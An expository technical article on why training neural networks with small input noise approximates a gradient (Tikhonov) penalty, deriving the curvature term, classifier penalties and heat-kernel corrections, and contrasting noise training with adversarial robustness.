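# Training with input noise as Tikhonov regularization in nonlinear networks

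## What are input noise, Tikhonov regularization and worst-case robustness?

Training with input noise adds a fresh random vector, usually Gaussian, to each input every time the neural network processes it during training. Tikhonov regularization, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, leaves the inputs unchanged and adds to the training loss a penalty on the squared size of a function's derivatives. Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) that the two methods lead to nearly the same network when the noise is small. Both limit how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Worst-case robustness concerns how much the output changes when an adversary, rather than chance, chooses the small change to the input.

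### Functions, losses and slopes

A neural network is a function f with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and returns an output f(x). For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, d is 3,072. Training means choosing the weights so that f(x) comes close to a known target t on a set of examples. For numerical targets, the difference f(x) − t is called the residual, and the usual training loss is its square, (f(x) − t)², averaged over the examples. A classifier returns a score for each class, and its usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right class.

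A network with a low training loss can still perform poorly on new data. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, a technical report from the same year, Bishop compares this problem to fitting a polynomial to noisy points. A polynomial with too few coefficients cannot follow the underlying curve, while one with too many also fits the noise and predicts new points badly. The second failure is called overfitting, and large networks are prone to it.

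Most of the theory depends on how f changes with x while the weights stay fixed. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the d slopes of f, one for each input coordinate. If the network has several outputs, the Jacobian stacks their gradients into a matrix. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change with x, and the Laplacian is the Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂, the gradient is (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁), so the slopes at the point (1, 1) are 5 and 3. The Hessian has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 0), and the Laplacian is 2 everywhere.

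In *Jitter Calculations*, an appendix to their textbook on neural networks, Reed and Marks (1999) interpret the Laplacian as a rough measure of how far a function's average just around a point differs from its value at the point. The Laplacian appears in the theory because input noise produces this kind of local average.

### A penalty on steepness, and noise on the data

Regularization usually means adding a penalty Ω to the training loss E, so that training minimizes

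E + λΩ(f).

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0 the function can bend through every training point, and at a very large λ the penalty swamps the data. For a function of one variable, Bishop writes Tikhonov's class of penalties as

Ω(f) = Σᵣ ∫ hᵣ(x) (dʳf/dxʳ)² dx,

where r runs from 0 up to some highest order, and each hᵣ(x) is a non-negative weight that sets how much the r-th derivative counts at x. Input noise leads to the case r = 1, where only the slope counts. In d dimensions that penalty is the average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over the data, and it goes by the name gradient penalty. For a linear model the name Tikhonov regularization usually refers to a penalty on the squared weights, which statisticians call ridge regression and neural network researchers call weight decay.

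Input noise changes the training data instead of the objective. *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (Reed and Marks, 1999) explains its effect as a blurring. The random vector is new each time, so the network never receives exactly the same input twice and cannot simply memorize a list of points and answers. Training without noise constrains the function only at the training points, whereas noise forces it to give roughly the right answer in a small cloud around each of them, and the simplest way to do that is to stay fairly flat there. On this account, the noise variance σ² plays the role of λ.

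### The linear case, where the match is exact

The blurring argument is only a heuristic, but for a linear model a few lines of algebra turn it into an identity. Let f(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of weights, and let the noise ξ have mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, with no correlation between coordinates. The error on a noisy input splits into the error on the clean input and a part that comes from the noise:

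t − w·(x + ξ) = (t − w·x) − w·ξ.

Squaring gives

(t − w·x)² − 2(t − w·x)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)².

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes, because w·ξ is as much positive as negative on average and the clean error does not depend on ξ. The last term is the variance of w·ξ. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, that variance is the sum of the terms wᵢ²σ², which is σ²‖w‖². The average loss is therefore

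(t − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²,

the ridge regression loss with λ = σ². With w = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the squared length of w is 9 + 16 = 25 and the added penalty is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, whatever x and t are.

This calculation does not require the noise to be small or Gaussian. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive the same penalty from a second-order approximation, which they note is exact for linear regression. Their formula has a factor of ½ because they start from half the squared error. If the model also has a constant term, or bias, the penalty does not include it, because shifting the input does not change the constant's contribution to the output.

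The penalty shrinks some weights more than others. Bishop's technical report derives the effect of weight decay on a quadratic loss, and the result applies directly here. If the inputs have mean square m along a principal direction of the data, the noise multiplies the fitted weight in that direction by m/(m + σ²). At σ = 0.1, a direction with m = 1 keeps 99% of its weight, while a direction with m = 0.01 keeps half. Noise therefore most strongly shrinks the weights that the data determine poorly, which are the ones most likely to reflect chance patterns in the training set.

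For a linear model, w is the gradient of f at every x, so penalizing the weights is the same as penalizing the slope, and ‖w‖² measures the steepness of the whole function. In a nonlinear network the two penalties differ, because the slope changes with x and no single weight vector gives it everywhere. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 0 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 3, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves the output by about 0.6 at x = 3 and hardly at all at x = 0. Because f is curved, the noise also shifts the average output, since the average of (x + ξ)² is x² + σ². A linear model has no such shift, which is why the middle term vanished in the linear calculation.

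The simple formula does not hold even for logistic regression, which is only mildly nonlinear. The model passes w·x through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p. Wager and colleagues find that input noise then adds a penalty of approximately ½σ²‖w‖² p(1 − p) for each training example. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same weights are penalized about 25 times less on an example that the model classifies with confidence. In ridge regression, the penalty does not depend on the model's confidence.

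The random feature model lies between linear models and fully trained nonlinear networks: a fixed random nonlinear layer feeds a linear layer, and only the linear layer learns. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) shows that Gaussian noise added to the data before training again acts, asymptotically, as a ridge penalty, but one that weights different directions differently. This result relies on the trainable part being linear, so when every layer learns, the argument has to start again from the function f itself.

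### Work before 1995

Before the theory was developed, Sietsma and Dow showed experimentally in 1991 that networks trained on noisy inputs could generalize better. Koistinen and Holmström, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise* (1991), connected the practice with kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts by averaging nearby examples. In the 1992 conference paper *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, Reed, Marks and Oh started from the observation that noise replaces the target function with a smoothed copy of itself. For one type of network with a single hidden layer, they could compute the effect of Gaussian noise exactly by rescaling the hidden units. This took a few seconds, while averaging over noisy samples had taken about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time.

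Matsuoka (1992) argued formally that adding noise to the inputs is equivalent to reducing the network's sensitivity to them. The conclusion was close to the modern one, but the derivation mishandled the second-order terms. *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"* (Grandvalet and Canu, 1995) corrected both the calculations and the conclusions. Webb (1994) derived the full expansion for small noise, which includes a term in the network's second derivatives. That term can be negative, which makes the full expression awkward to use as a penalty. Bishop showed that the term vanishes, to leading order, at the function that minimizes the loss, and that the rest has Tikhonov's form.

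### Average case and worst case

These papers were about generalization, that is, accuracy on new inputs from the same source. Robustness is a separate matter: whether the output stays right when something perturbs the input. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, set out the two standard ways to measure it. With L for the loss on one example, average-case robustness means a low value of

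average over (x, t) of [ average over ξ of L(f(x + ξ), t) ],

and worst-case or adversarial robustness means a low value of

average over (x, t) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), t) ].

Training with input noise minimizes the average-case expression directly. The worst-case expression is the same except that it replaces the inner average over perturbations δ with a maximum, which requires a limit ε on the size of δ. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and as Rice and colleagues note, a worst case over all of it would be meaningless because the perturbed input could lie arbitrarily far from x.

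The size of a perturbation depends on the distance used to measure it. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every coordinate move by up to ε independently. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has ℓ2 size 0.5 and ℓ∞ size 0.4. The two sizes can differ much more in an image. Changing each of 3,072 colour values by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ2 size 1.74, which a person would barely notice.

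Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too small to see, called adversarial perturbations, could make image classifiers fail badly. As *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains, a random perturbation is statistically independent of both the input and the network, whereas an attacker crafts an adversarial one for a particular input and network. The attacker usually follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, in the direction that increases the loss.

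Adversarial training uses this search to train the network. For each example, an algorithm looks for the perturbation within distance ε that raises the loss most, and training then lowers the loss on that perturbed input. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss and moves the result back within distance ε whenever a step goes beyond it.

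*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these ways of training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using ResNet-18, a common image network. The noise was uniform within an ℓ∞ limit, and the attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of searches for adversarial inputs.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Correct answers that survive noise of size 0.03 | Correct answers that survive noise of size 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
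|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Uniform input noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Noise training clearly improved the network's resistance to random noise, including noise about four times larger than the noise in training, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It did not measurably improve resistance to the attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and took ten times as long per pass through the data, but the network classified nearly half the test images correctly under attack. Adversarial training also improved resistance to random noise more than noise training did.

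The noise in this experiment was weak, equivalent to a σ of about 0.018 per colour value, so the implied penalty on steepness was also weak. Stronger noise might do somewhat better. But Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained with noise had near-zero accuracy under attack across all the datasets and architectures they tried, including large vision transformers.

Input noise training does not make a network safe from an adversary, which seems to conflict with the theory. The training penalizes the gradient and so favours functions that *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) describes as flat in the neighbourhood of the data. A function that is flat around an input should change little under any small perturbation, including one chosen by an adversary.

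## How does small input noise become a gradient penalty?

The claim that input noise favours flat functions rests on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slopes and second derivatives there. For squared error, the expansion produces a gradient penalty and a curvature term that depends on the network's second derivatives and current errors. Training with noise therefore amounts to a gradient penalty only where the curvature term is negligible.

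### Averaging the loss over the noise

Let L(x) be the loss on one example as a function of the input, with the weights and the target held fixed. If L is smooth, then for a small noise vector ξ

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Because the noise is new each time, training over many passes minimizes the average of the left-hand side over ξ. On the right-hand side only the noise is random, so the calculation needs just two facts about it. Each ξᵢ averages to zero, which removes the whole first-order sum. The product ξᵢξⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ, because the coordinates are uncorrelated, and to σ² when they are the same. Only the diagonal second derivatives survive:

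average of L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) ΔL(x).

Here ΔL is the Laplacian of the loss with respect to the input. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, derive the result in this form and note that it holds for any loss function. Any small noise with mean zero, uncorrelated coordinates and equal variances gives the same second-order term, whether or not it is Gaussian.

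The slope of the loss drops out of the average because noise moves the input uphill as often as downhill, and the effects cancel. If the loss is shaped like a bowl around x, noise in any direction increases it, so the average rises. The penalty depends on the network's slope because squaring the error turns that slope into curvature in the loss. For example, f(x) = 3x has no curvature, but with target 0 its squared-error loss ½(3x)² has second derivative 9, the square of the slope.

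The first-order cancellation depends on the noise having mean zero. Impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with extreme values, generally has a nonzero mean because a bright pixel can move much further down than up. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies the same expansion to impulse noise and finds that a term in the first derivatives of the loss remains alongside the second-order term.

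The expansion also requires the network function to be smooth. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, x) and has a kink at zero. Away from the kink, its second derivative is zero. At the kink, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ raises the average output from 0 to about 0.4σ. No second-order expansion at that point can capture this effect, because it is of order σ rather than σ².

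### The two terms for squared error

For the squared error, take L = ½(f − t)², where the ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The chain rule gives the first derivative in coordinate i as (f − t) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Differentiating this product again gives

∂²L/∂xᵢ² = (∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f − t) ∂²f/∂xᵢ².

Summing over the coordinates and multiplying by σ²/2 gives the added loss:

(σ²/2) [ ‖∇f‖² + (f − t) Δf ].

The first term is the gradient penalty and the second is the curvature term. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) gives a simpler derivation that replaces f(x + ξ) with its linear approximation before squaring, which produces only the gradient penalty. This omits the curvature term, which comes from multiplying the second-order part of f by the residual when the error is squared and is also of order σ². An appendix to the book includes the curvature term, as any derivation that keeps every term of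 that order must.

Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, separates the same two effects without assuming that the noise is small. Adding and subtracting f(x) inside the squared error gives, for noise of any size,

average of (f(x + ξ) − t)² = (f(x) − t)² + average of (f(x + ξ) − f(x))² + 2 (f(x) − t) × average of (f(x + ξ) − f(x)).

The second term on the right measures how much the output moves under noise, and for small noise it is about σ²‖∇f‖². The third term multiplies the residual by the shift in the average output, which is about (σ²/2)Δf. In a nonlinear network, this shift either worsens the error or partly corrects it. Leen's analysis covers any small random transformation of the input, such as rotations or translations of an image. Input noise is the special case in which the transformation adds a random vector.

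The network f(x) = x² at x = 1 with target t = 0 provides a check by hand. The slope is 2, the second derivative is 2 and the residual is 1, so the added loss is

(σ²/2)(2² + 1 × 2) = 3σ².

The second-order formula closely matches a direct calculation. The noisy loss is ½(1 + ξ)⁴, and for Gaussian noise its average is ½ + 3σ² + 1.5σ⁴. With σ = 0.1, the exact increase is 0.03015, and the second-order formula gives 0.03.

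For the same network at x = 0 with target t = 1, the slope is zero, the residual is −1 and the second derivative is still 2, so the added loss is −σ². Noise lowers the loss here because the output is at its minimum and below the target, so moving the input in either direction raises the output towards the target.

The second-order formula can be a poor training objective because its penalty can be negative and has no lower bound. Suppose that the network is f(x) = cx², with c adjustable, and that the only training example is x = 0 with t = 1. The formula gives an added loss of −cσ², which falls without limit as c grows, so minimizing it would produce an ever sharper spike. Training with actual noise avoids this problem. The true noisy loss is ½ − cσ² + 1.5c²σ⁴, which stops falling at c = 1/(3σ²) and can never be negative, since it is an average of squares. Bishop removes the curvature term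 both because it leaves the formula without a lower bound and because finding how the network's second derivatives change with its weights takes a lot of computation.

### A misplaced factor of one half

Bishop's formula for squared error, equation (11) of the 1995 paper, has an extra factor of ½ on the curvature term. For the example at x = 1, it gives (σ²/2)(4 + 1) = 2.5σ² instead of 3σ². Jacobsen and colleagues repeat the extra factor in their 2025 restatement, while Rifai and colleagues have the correct coefficient.

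Bishop's 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, contained a version of the same mistake for general transformations of the input. Svensén and Bishop (2011) corrected it in *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning Errata and Additional Comments* by giving the gradient and curvature terms the same coefficient.

The factor-of-two mistake in the curvature term has no effect where that term is zero, and both the 1995 paper and the 2025 restatement later drop the term. But it matters to anyone who uses the full formula to predict how noise affects a network that still makes errors.

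### Bishop's argument for dropping the curvature term

Bishop's argument concerns the network at the end of training. The target t need not be a fixed function of x. Two identical inputs can have different targets, for instance because of measurement error. Let t̄(x) be the conditional mean, the average target among all cases with input x. If data are unlimited, the loss contains every such case in its natural proportion, and averaging the curvature term over the targets gives

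(σ²/2) (f(x) − t̄(x)) Δf(x).

Individual residuals can therefore be large without contributing anything, provided that they average to zero at each x.

Without noise, the function that minimizes the expected squared error is t̄. Small noise adds terms of order σ² to the loss, so the new minimizer f differs from t̄ by an amount of order σ². (Bishop's textbook at first stated the corresponding difference one order too large, and Svensén and Bishop corrected that too.) The curvature term multiplies f − t̄ by another σ², so that term is of order σ⁴ and can be dropped, since the expansion already neglects terms of that order. The remaining penalty is (σ²/2)‖∇f‖², averaged over the inputs, which is never negative.

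The argument assumes unlimited data, or at least enough that the average residual near each x is meaningful. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent t̄ and that training finds the global minimum. A straight line fitted to a curved target is not flexible enough, however much data there is, so its residuals keep the same sign over whole regions of the input space.

Even under these assumptions, the argument proves less than Bishop concludes. Bishop writes that the same network function minimizes the loss with and without the curvature term. But a term can be zero at a point and still have a slope there, and it is the slope that moves a minimum. An example with one adjustable weight shows the size of the effect. Let the inputs be spread evenly along a line, let the target be sin(kx) with no measurement error, and let the network be f(x) = A sin(kx). Without noise the best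 amplitude is A = 1. Averaged over x, the three parts of the loss are:

- clean loss: ¼(A − 1)²
- gradient penalty: ¼σ²k²A²
- curvature term: −¼σ²k²A(A − 1)

The curvature term is zero at A = 1, but its slope with respect to A there is half that of the gradient penalty and opposite in sign, so it cancels half of the penalty's pull towards zero. Minimizing the clean loss plus the gradient penalty gives A = 1/(1 + σ²k²), or roughly 1 − σ²k². Including the curvature term gives A = 1 − σ²k²/2, which agrees to first order in σ² with the exact answer for Gaussian noise, A = exp(−σ²k²/2). For k = 3 and σ = 0.1, noise reduces the amplitude to 0.956, while the gradient penalty with the same σ² reduces it to 0.917.

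For a general smooth target, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the functions learned by noise training and by the gradient penalty differ by (σ²/2)Δt̄(x), to order σ². The difference is zero for a linear target, which is consistent with the exact match between noise and ridge regression. For a curved target, it can be as large as the smoothing effect itself. Bishop's result therefore correctly describes the kind of function that noise favours and the value of the loss at the minimum, but it does not establish that the two methods smooth a curved function by equal amounts.

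### Networks that fit every training point

Modern networks often have more weights than training examples and can reach zero training loss. Jacobsen and colleagues use this fact to drop the curvature term without assuming unlimited data or averaging over targets. If the network interpolates the data, meaning f(x) = t at every training point, then every residual is zero and so is every curvature term.

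It also avoids the problem in the sine example, provided that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The clean loss and the curvature term are both zero for all of them, so to order σ² their noisy losses differ only through the gradient penalty. As σ goes to zero, noise training therefore selects the perfect fits with the smallest average squared slope at the training points. The curvature term still varies with the weights near a perfect fit and so moves them slightly away from it, but this changes the loss only at order σ⁴ and does not affect the choice. Leen made essentially this point in a footnote: if the data leave the weights underdetermined, only the weights that fit optimally matter, and for those the residual term vanishes.

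Reed and Marks trained a network with 671 weights on only 31 points in the plane, which left a great deal of freedom in the weights. They first overtrained it deliberately without noise, and it learned an excessively complex boundary between two classes. They then trained it from the same starting weights for the same time, adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the inputs, and it learned a much smoother boundary.

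The interpolation argument applies only to the training points. Reed and Marks point out that noise reduces the gradient there, whereas conventional regularization usually aims to reduce it for all x. The difference matters little with unlimited data, because training inputs then cover every region where new inputs occur, but with 31 points the penalty doesn't directly affect most of the plane.

Interpolation is also an assumption about the trained network, and input noise makes it less likely to hold. If two training points lie within about σ of each other and have different targets, their noisy copies overlap and no smooth function can fit both sets. The network then outputs values between the two targets, so its residuals at those training points are not zero. Measurement error in the targets makes such conflicts more likely.

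### What remains when neither argument applies

A network may meet neither set of conditions. It may be too small to represent t̄, or a limited dataset may contain conflicting targets that the network cannot fit simultaneously. No network meets either set early in training, when its errors are still large. In these cases, the curvature term remains at order σ², the same order as the gradient penalty.

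The effect of the Laplacian term depends on the sign of the average error, f − t̄. Where the network undershoots, this error is negative, and a larger Laplacian lowers the loss. The function becomes more bowl-shaped, so noise raises its average output towards the target. Where the network overshoots, a more dome-shaped function lowers the loss. Rifai and colleagues warn that a consistent overshoot or undershoot may encourage very high curvature, which is the opposite of smoothing and could trap training in a poor local minimum. They propose keeping the clean inputs in the squared error and adding noise only to the inputs at which a separate gradient penalty is computed. This removes the product of residual and Laplacian, and the noise instead adds a penalty on the squared second derivatives.

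In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) measured the leftover terms in networks with Gaussian noise added at the input and at every hidden layer. They computed the part of the added loss that depends only on first derivatives of the network, and estimated the rest, including the curvature term, by averaging over 1,000 noise samples. In untrained six-layer networks with 256 units per layer and noise variances from 0.1 to 4, the first-derivative part was larger than the rest for every random initialization and data batch they tried, both on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of house prices. It remained larger throughout the first 100 steps of training.

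These networks had not yet fitted anything, so neither Bishop's argument nor interpolation can explain the result. Camuto and colleagues instead attribute it to width. Sufficiently wide networks behave almost like linear functions early in training, so their higher derivatives contribute little. The curvature term can also be positive for one example and negative for the next, so its contributions can partly cancel, whereas the gradient penalty is a sum of squares and accumulates over examples. Still, a remainder smaller than the gradient penalty need not be negligible. The experiment supports the gradient penalty as the main effect of noise in wide, nearly linear networks, but not as an exact replacement for the noise in every network.

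A year after Bishop's paper, An (1996) reached a more guarded conclusion in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*. An derived the objective functions for noise added at several places in a network and found that input noise introduces penalty terms "related to, but distinct from" those of standard regularization. Input noise encourages the output to be a smooth function of the input, but its full penalty is not one of the usual regularizers. The sine example fits this description, since the curvature term there halves the shrinkage. Later work also tends to qualify the equivalence. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, cites it as holding "under certain conditions".

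An's comparison also shows that the effect of noise depends on where it enters. Small noise at the output only adds a constant to the objective. For squared error, if an independent error ζ with mean zero is added to f − t, the average of ½(f − t + ζ)² is ½(f − t)² plus half the variance of ζ, which does not depend on the weights. Output noise therefore cannot improve generalization. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalization on both a regression problem and a classification problem, while weight noise helped only with classification.

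### The penalty for classifiers

For a classifier with two classes, let the target t be 0 or 1 and let y be the probability that the network gives to class 1. Its cross-entropy loss is

L = −t ln y − (1 − t) ln(1 − y).

Bishop applies the same expansion to this loss and obtains three terms, two of which contain the residual y − t. The function that minimizes the expected cross-entropy is again the conditional mean of t, which is now the true probability of class 1 at x. The two residual terms therefore average out to leading order, as in the squared-error case, and the penalty that remains is

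(σ²/2) ‖∇y‖² / (y(1 − y)).

Bishop notes that this is not of the standard Tikhonov form, because the weight on the squared slope depends on the network's own output. The division by y(1 − y) seems to make the penalty grow as y approaches 0 or 1. In fact it usually shrinks, as becomes clear from the logit a, the raw score that the network converts into a probability by y = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The slope of this conversion is y(1 − y), so ∇y = y(1 − y)∇a, and the penalty becomes

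(σ²/2) y(1 − y) ‖∇a‖².

Near y = 0 or y = 1 the sigmoid is almost flat, so a change in the logit hardly changes the probability, and the penalty shrinks as it does in logistic regression. In a nonlinear network, though, the logit's gradient ∇a varies with x instead of being a fixed weight vector.

The logit also simplifies the full expression. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to a gives y(1 − y), without any reference to the target, so before any term is dropped the Laplacian of the loss is

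ΔL = y(1 − y) ‖∇a‖² + (y − t) Δa.

Only one term now contains the residual. In logistic regression the logit is linear, so Δa is zero and the second-order penalty can be derived without assuming anything about the residuals. In a nonlinear network the residual term matters most for confident mistakes. If y = 0.99 and the target is t = 0, the squared slope of the logit has a weight of about 0.01, while the Laplacian of the logit has a weight of 0.99.

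Interpolation is less helpful for classifiers than for squared error. Suppose that t = 1 and training pushes y towards 1. The residual goes to zero, but so does the factor y(1 − y), and at the same rate:

ΔL = (1 − y) [ y‖∇a‖² − Δa ].

As the fit becomes nearly perfect, both terms shrink together, so the curvature term does not become small compared with the gradient penalty. Keeping only the gradient penalty is easier to justify when the classes overlap, because the best y then lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the residuals average to zero while y(1 − y) does not. The problem in the sine example can still occur with overlapping classes, because the curvature term can have a nonzero slope at the minimum.

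The fading factor y(1 − y) also makes a small penalty a less reliable sign of a stable decision. Suppose an input has a = 5, so that y is about 0.993, and all the network's logits are doubled. The squared slope of the logit becomes four times as large, but y(1 − y) falls from about 0.0066 to 0.000045, so the penalty shrinks by a factor of about 37. The decision boundary does not move, because doubling a logit does not change its sign. A classifier can therefore reduce its noise penalty by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary further from the data.

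The same structure carries over to several classes. Camuto and colleagues use the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, which depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the label. Its diagonal entries are p_c(1 − p_c), where p_c is the probability of class c, and its off-diagonal entries are −p_c p_k for each pair of different classes c and k. With noise at the input only, the full gradient part of the added loss is

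(σ²/2) Σ_c p_c ‖∇a_c − g‖²,

where a_c is the logit for class c and g is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities. The penalty thus falls on differences between the slopes of the classes' logits. Adding the same function to every logit has no effect on it, as one would expect, because it has no effect on the probabilities either. If one class has nearly all the probability, g is close to that class's own gradient, the other classes have almost no weight, and the penalty again fades. Camuto and colleagues' own written-out version of the penalty keeps only the diagonal entries and so omits the interaction between classes.

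### Three procedures from one expansion

Bishop draws a practical conclusion from the derivation: three procedures give equivalent results when the noise is small.

1. Add noise to the inputs during training and minimize the ordinary loss.
2. Leave the inputs clean and minimize the ordinary loss plus the gradient penalty.
3. Train on clean inputs with the ordinary loss, then adjust the weights once with a formula.

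The third procedure is the least familiar. Let w* be the weights that minimize the clean loss E, let R be the penalty without its factor σ², and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to the weights, not the inputs. At w* the slope of E is zero. After a small change Δw in the weights, its slope is approximately HΔw. At the new minimum this must balance the slope of the penalty, so HΔw + σ²∇R = 0, where ∇R is the gradient of R with respect to the weights. Solving for the change gives

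Δw = −σ² H⁻¹ ∇R.

For n training examples, the gradient penalty R is the sum of ‖∇f‖² over the examples, divided by 2n. Bishop's printed correction formula omits the factor 1/(2n), although the definition of the penalty a few equations earlier includes it.

As in the linear case, the weights move furthest in the directions that the data determine poorly. Dropping the curvature term leaves only the gradient penalty, so the formula for the correction needs only second derivatives of the network. This was attractive in 1995 because the curvature term requires third derivatives, which Bishop considered too cumbersome for practical use.

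In the sine example with k = 3 and σ = 0.1, the one-off correction based on the gradient penalty gives an amplitude of 0.910, close to the 0.917 from minimizing the penalized loss directly. The gap between these two amplitudes shrinks faster than σ² as the noise gets weaker. Training with noise gives 0.956, and the one-off correction gives 0.955 if it includes the curvature term with its proper coefficient.

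The correction also assumes that H has an inverse, which fails for networks with many more weights than examples. With squared error, a single output and 31 training points, the clean loss at a perfect fit curves in at most 31 independent directions in weight space. A network with 671 weights therefore has at least 640 directions in which the loss does not curve, so H⁻¹ does not exist. Noise may then move the solution far from the clean one, because it selects among perfect fits that may lie far apart.

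Leen adds that the equivalence applies only to the optimal weights, not to the course of training. The full noise penalty and the gradient penalty can shape the loss differently away from the minimum, so gradient descent may approach it at different speeds. If a network has many local minima or its training stops early, the two methods can therefore produce different functions even when their best solutions agree.

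## How small must the noise be, and can an explicit penalty replace it?

The gradient penalty comes from an expansion that stops at order σ². For Gaussian noise one can write out the full series, and the omitted terms grow with the noise strength, the sharpness of the function and often the number of input coordinates. Several groups have also compared training with noise to training with an explicit penalty, and in some of these experiments the results agree more closely than the theory suggests.

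### Gaussian noise as heat flow

Most early papers replaced the noisy loss with its second-order approximation. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, studied the average itself and connected it with the heat kernel, the function that describes how heat spreads from a single point. The heat kernel is a Gaussian whose variance grows with time. If L(x) is the temperature at the point x, then averaging L over Gaussian noise gives the temperature after the heat has spread for a while, and stronger noise corresponds to a longer time. With the noise variance s = σ² as the clock, the averaged loss u obeys the heat equation

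∂u/∂s = ½ Δu, starting from u = L at s = 0.

Each further derivative with respect to s brings in another factor of ½Δ, so the Taylor series in s is

average of L(x + ξ) = L + (σ²/2) ΔL + (σ⁴/8) Δ²L + (σ⁶/48) Δ³L + …

Here Δ²L is the Laplacian of the Laplacian. The second term is the one that produces the gradient penalty and the curvature term.

The function sin(kx) shows when the later terms matter. Its Laplacian is −k² sin(kx), so averaging over noise multiplies it by 1 − a + a²/2 − …, which sums to exp(−a), where a = σ²k²/2. For σ = 0.1 and k = 3, the first two terms give 0.955 and the exact factor is 0.956. For the same σ and k = 30, the exact factor is 0.011, but the first two terms give −3.5 and the first three give 6.6. The second-order formula, which keeps only the first two terms, is therefore accurate only when σ is well below 1/k, which is about a sixth of the wavelength.

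An explicit gradient penalty doesn't blow up like this, because training minimizes it together with the loss, but it still smooths differently from noise. In the earlier sine example, where k was 3, the penalty shrank the wave more than noise did. At k = 30 it shrinks the wave less, to 0.10 of its original height, while noise shrinks it to 0.011. Changing the penalty's weight changes the frequency at which both shrink the wave equally, but no weight makes them match at every frequency.

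The fourth-order term also contains something that the gradient penalty lacks. For the squared error L = ½(f − t)², it is

(σ⁴/8) [ 2‖∇²f‖² + (Δf)² + 4 ∇f·∇(Δf) + (f − t) Δ²f ],

where ‖∇²f‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. Suppose that the network fits a training point exactly and has zero slope there. The gradient penalty is then zero, but the first two terms in the bracket remain, and they penalize curvature. For f(x) = 50x² at x = 0 with target 0, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss from 0 to 0.375. Rifai and colleagues describe the extreme case: at the tip of an infinitely thin spike the slope is zero, although the function drops away on every side. Penalizing the slope at a point guarantees flatness only for infinitesimal moves, whereas noise tests the function at a distance set by σ.

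One way to approximate strong noise is to apply a weak penalty repeatedly, just as letting heat spread for a long time is equivalent to letting it spread for many short times in a row. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, start from a trained network and train a second one to match its outputs under a small gradient penalty, then a third to match the second, and so on. For a wave with σk = 1.5, exact Gaussian averaging leaves an amplitude of 0.32. A single step with the full penalty leaves 0.47, while five steps with a fifth of the penalty each leave 0.36.

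In practice, the steps that Campbell and colleagues use smooth a network as heat flow would, but by an amount that doesn't correspond to a known σ. The formula they minimize gives the penalty twice the weight that the heat equation requires, and they multiply it by a further 5 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and by 100 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. They report that without the multiplier, the matching error could swamp the penalty early in training. The procedure is also slow, with five steps on CIFAR-10 taking five times as long as training the original network.

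### Noise in many dimensions

Noise can be small in each coordinate but large as a whole vector. Its typical length is σ√d, so noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a distance of about 5.5. Whether the second-order formula remains accurate at this distance depends on how many directions the loss curves in.

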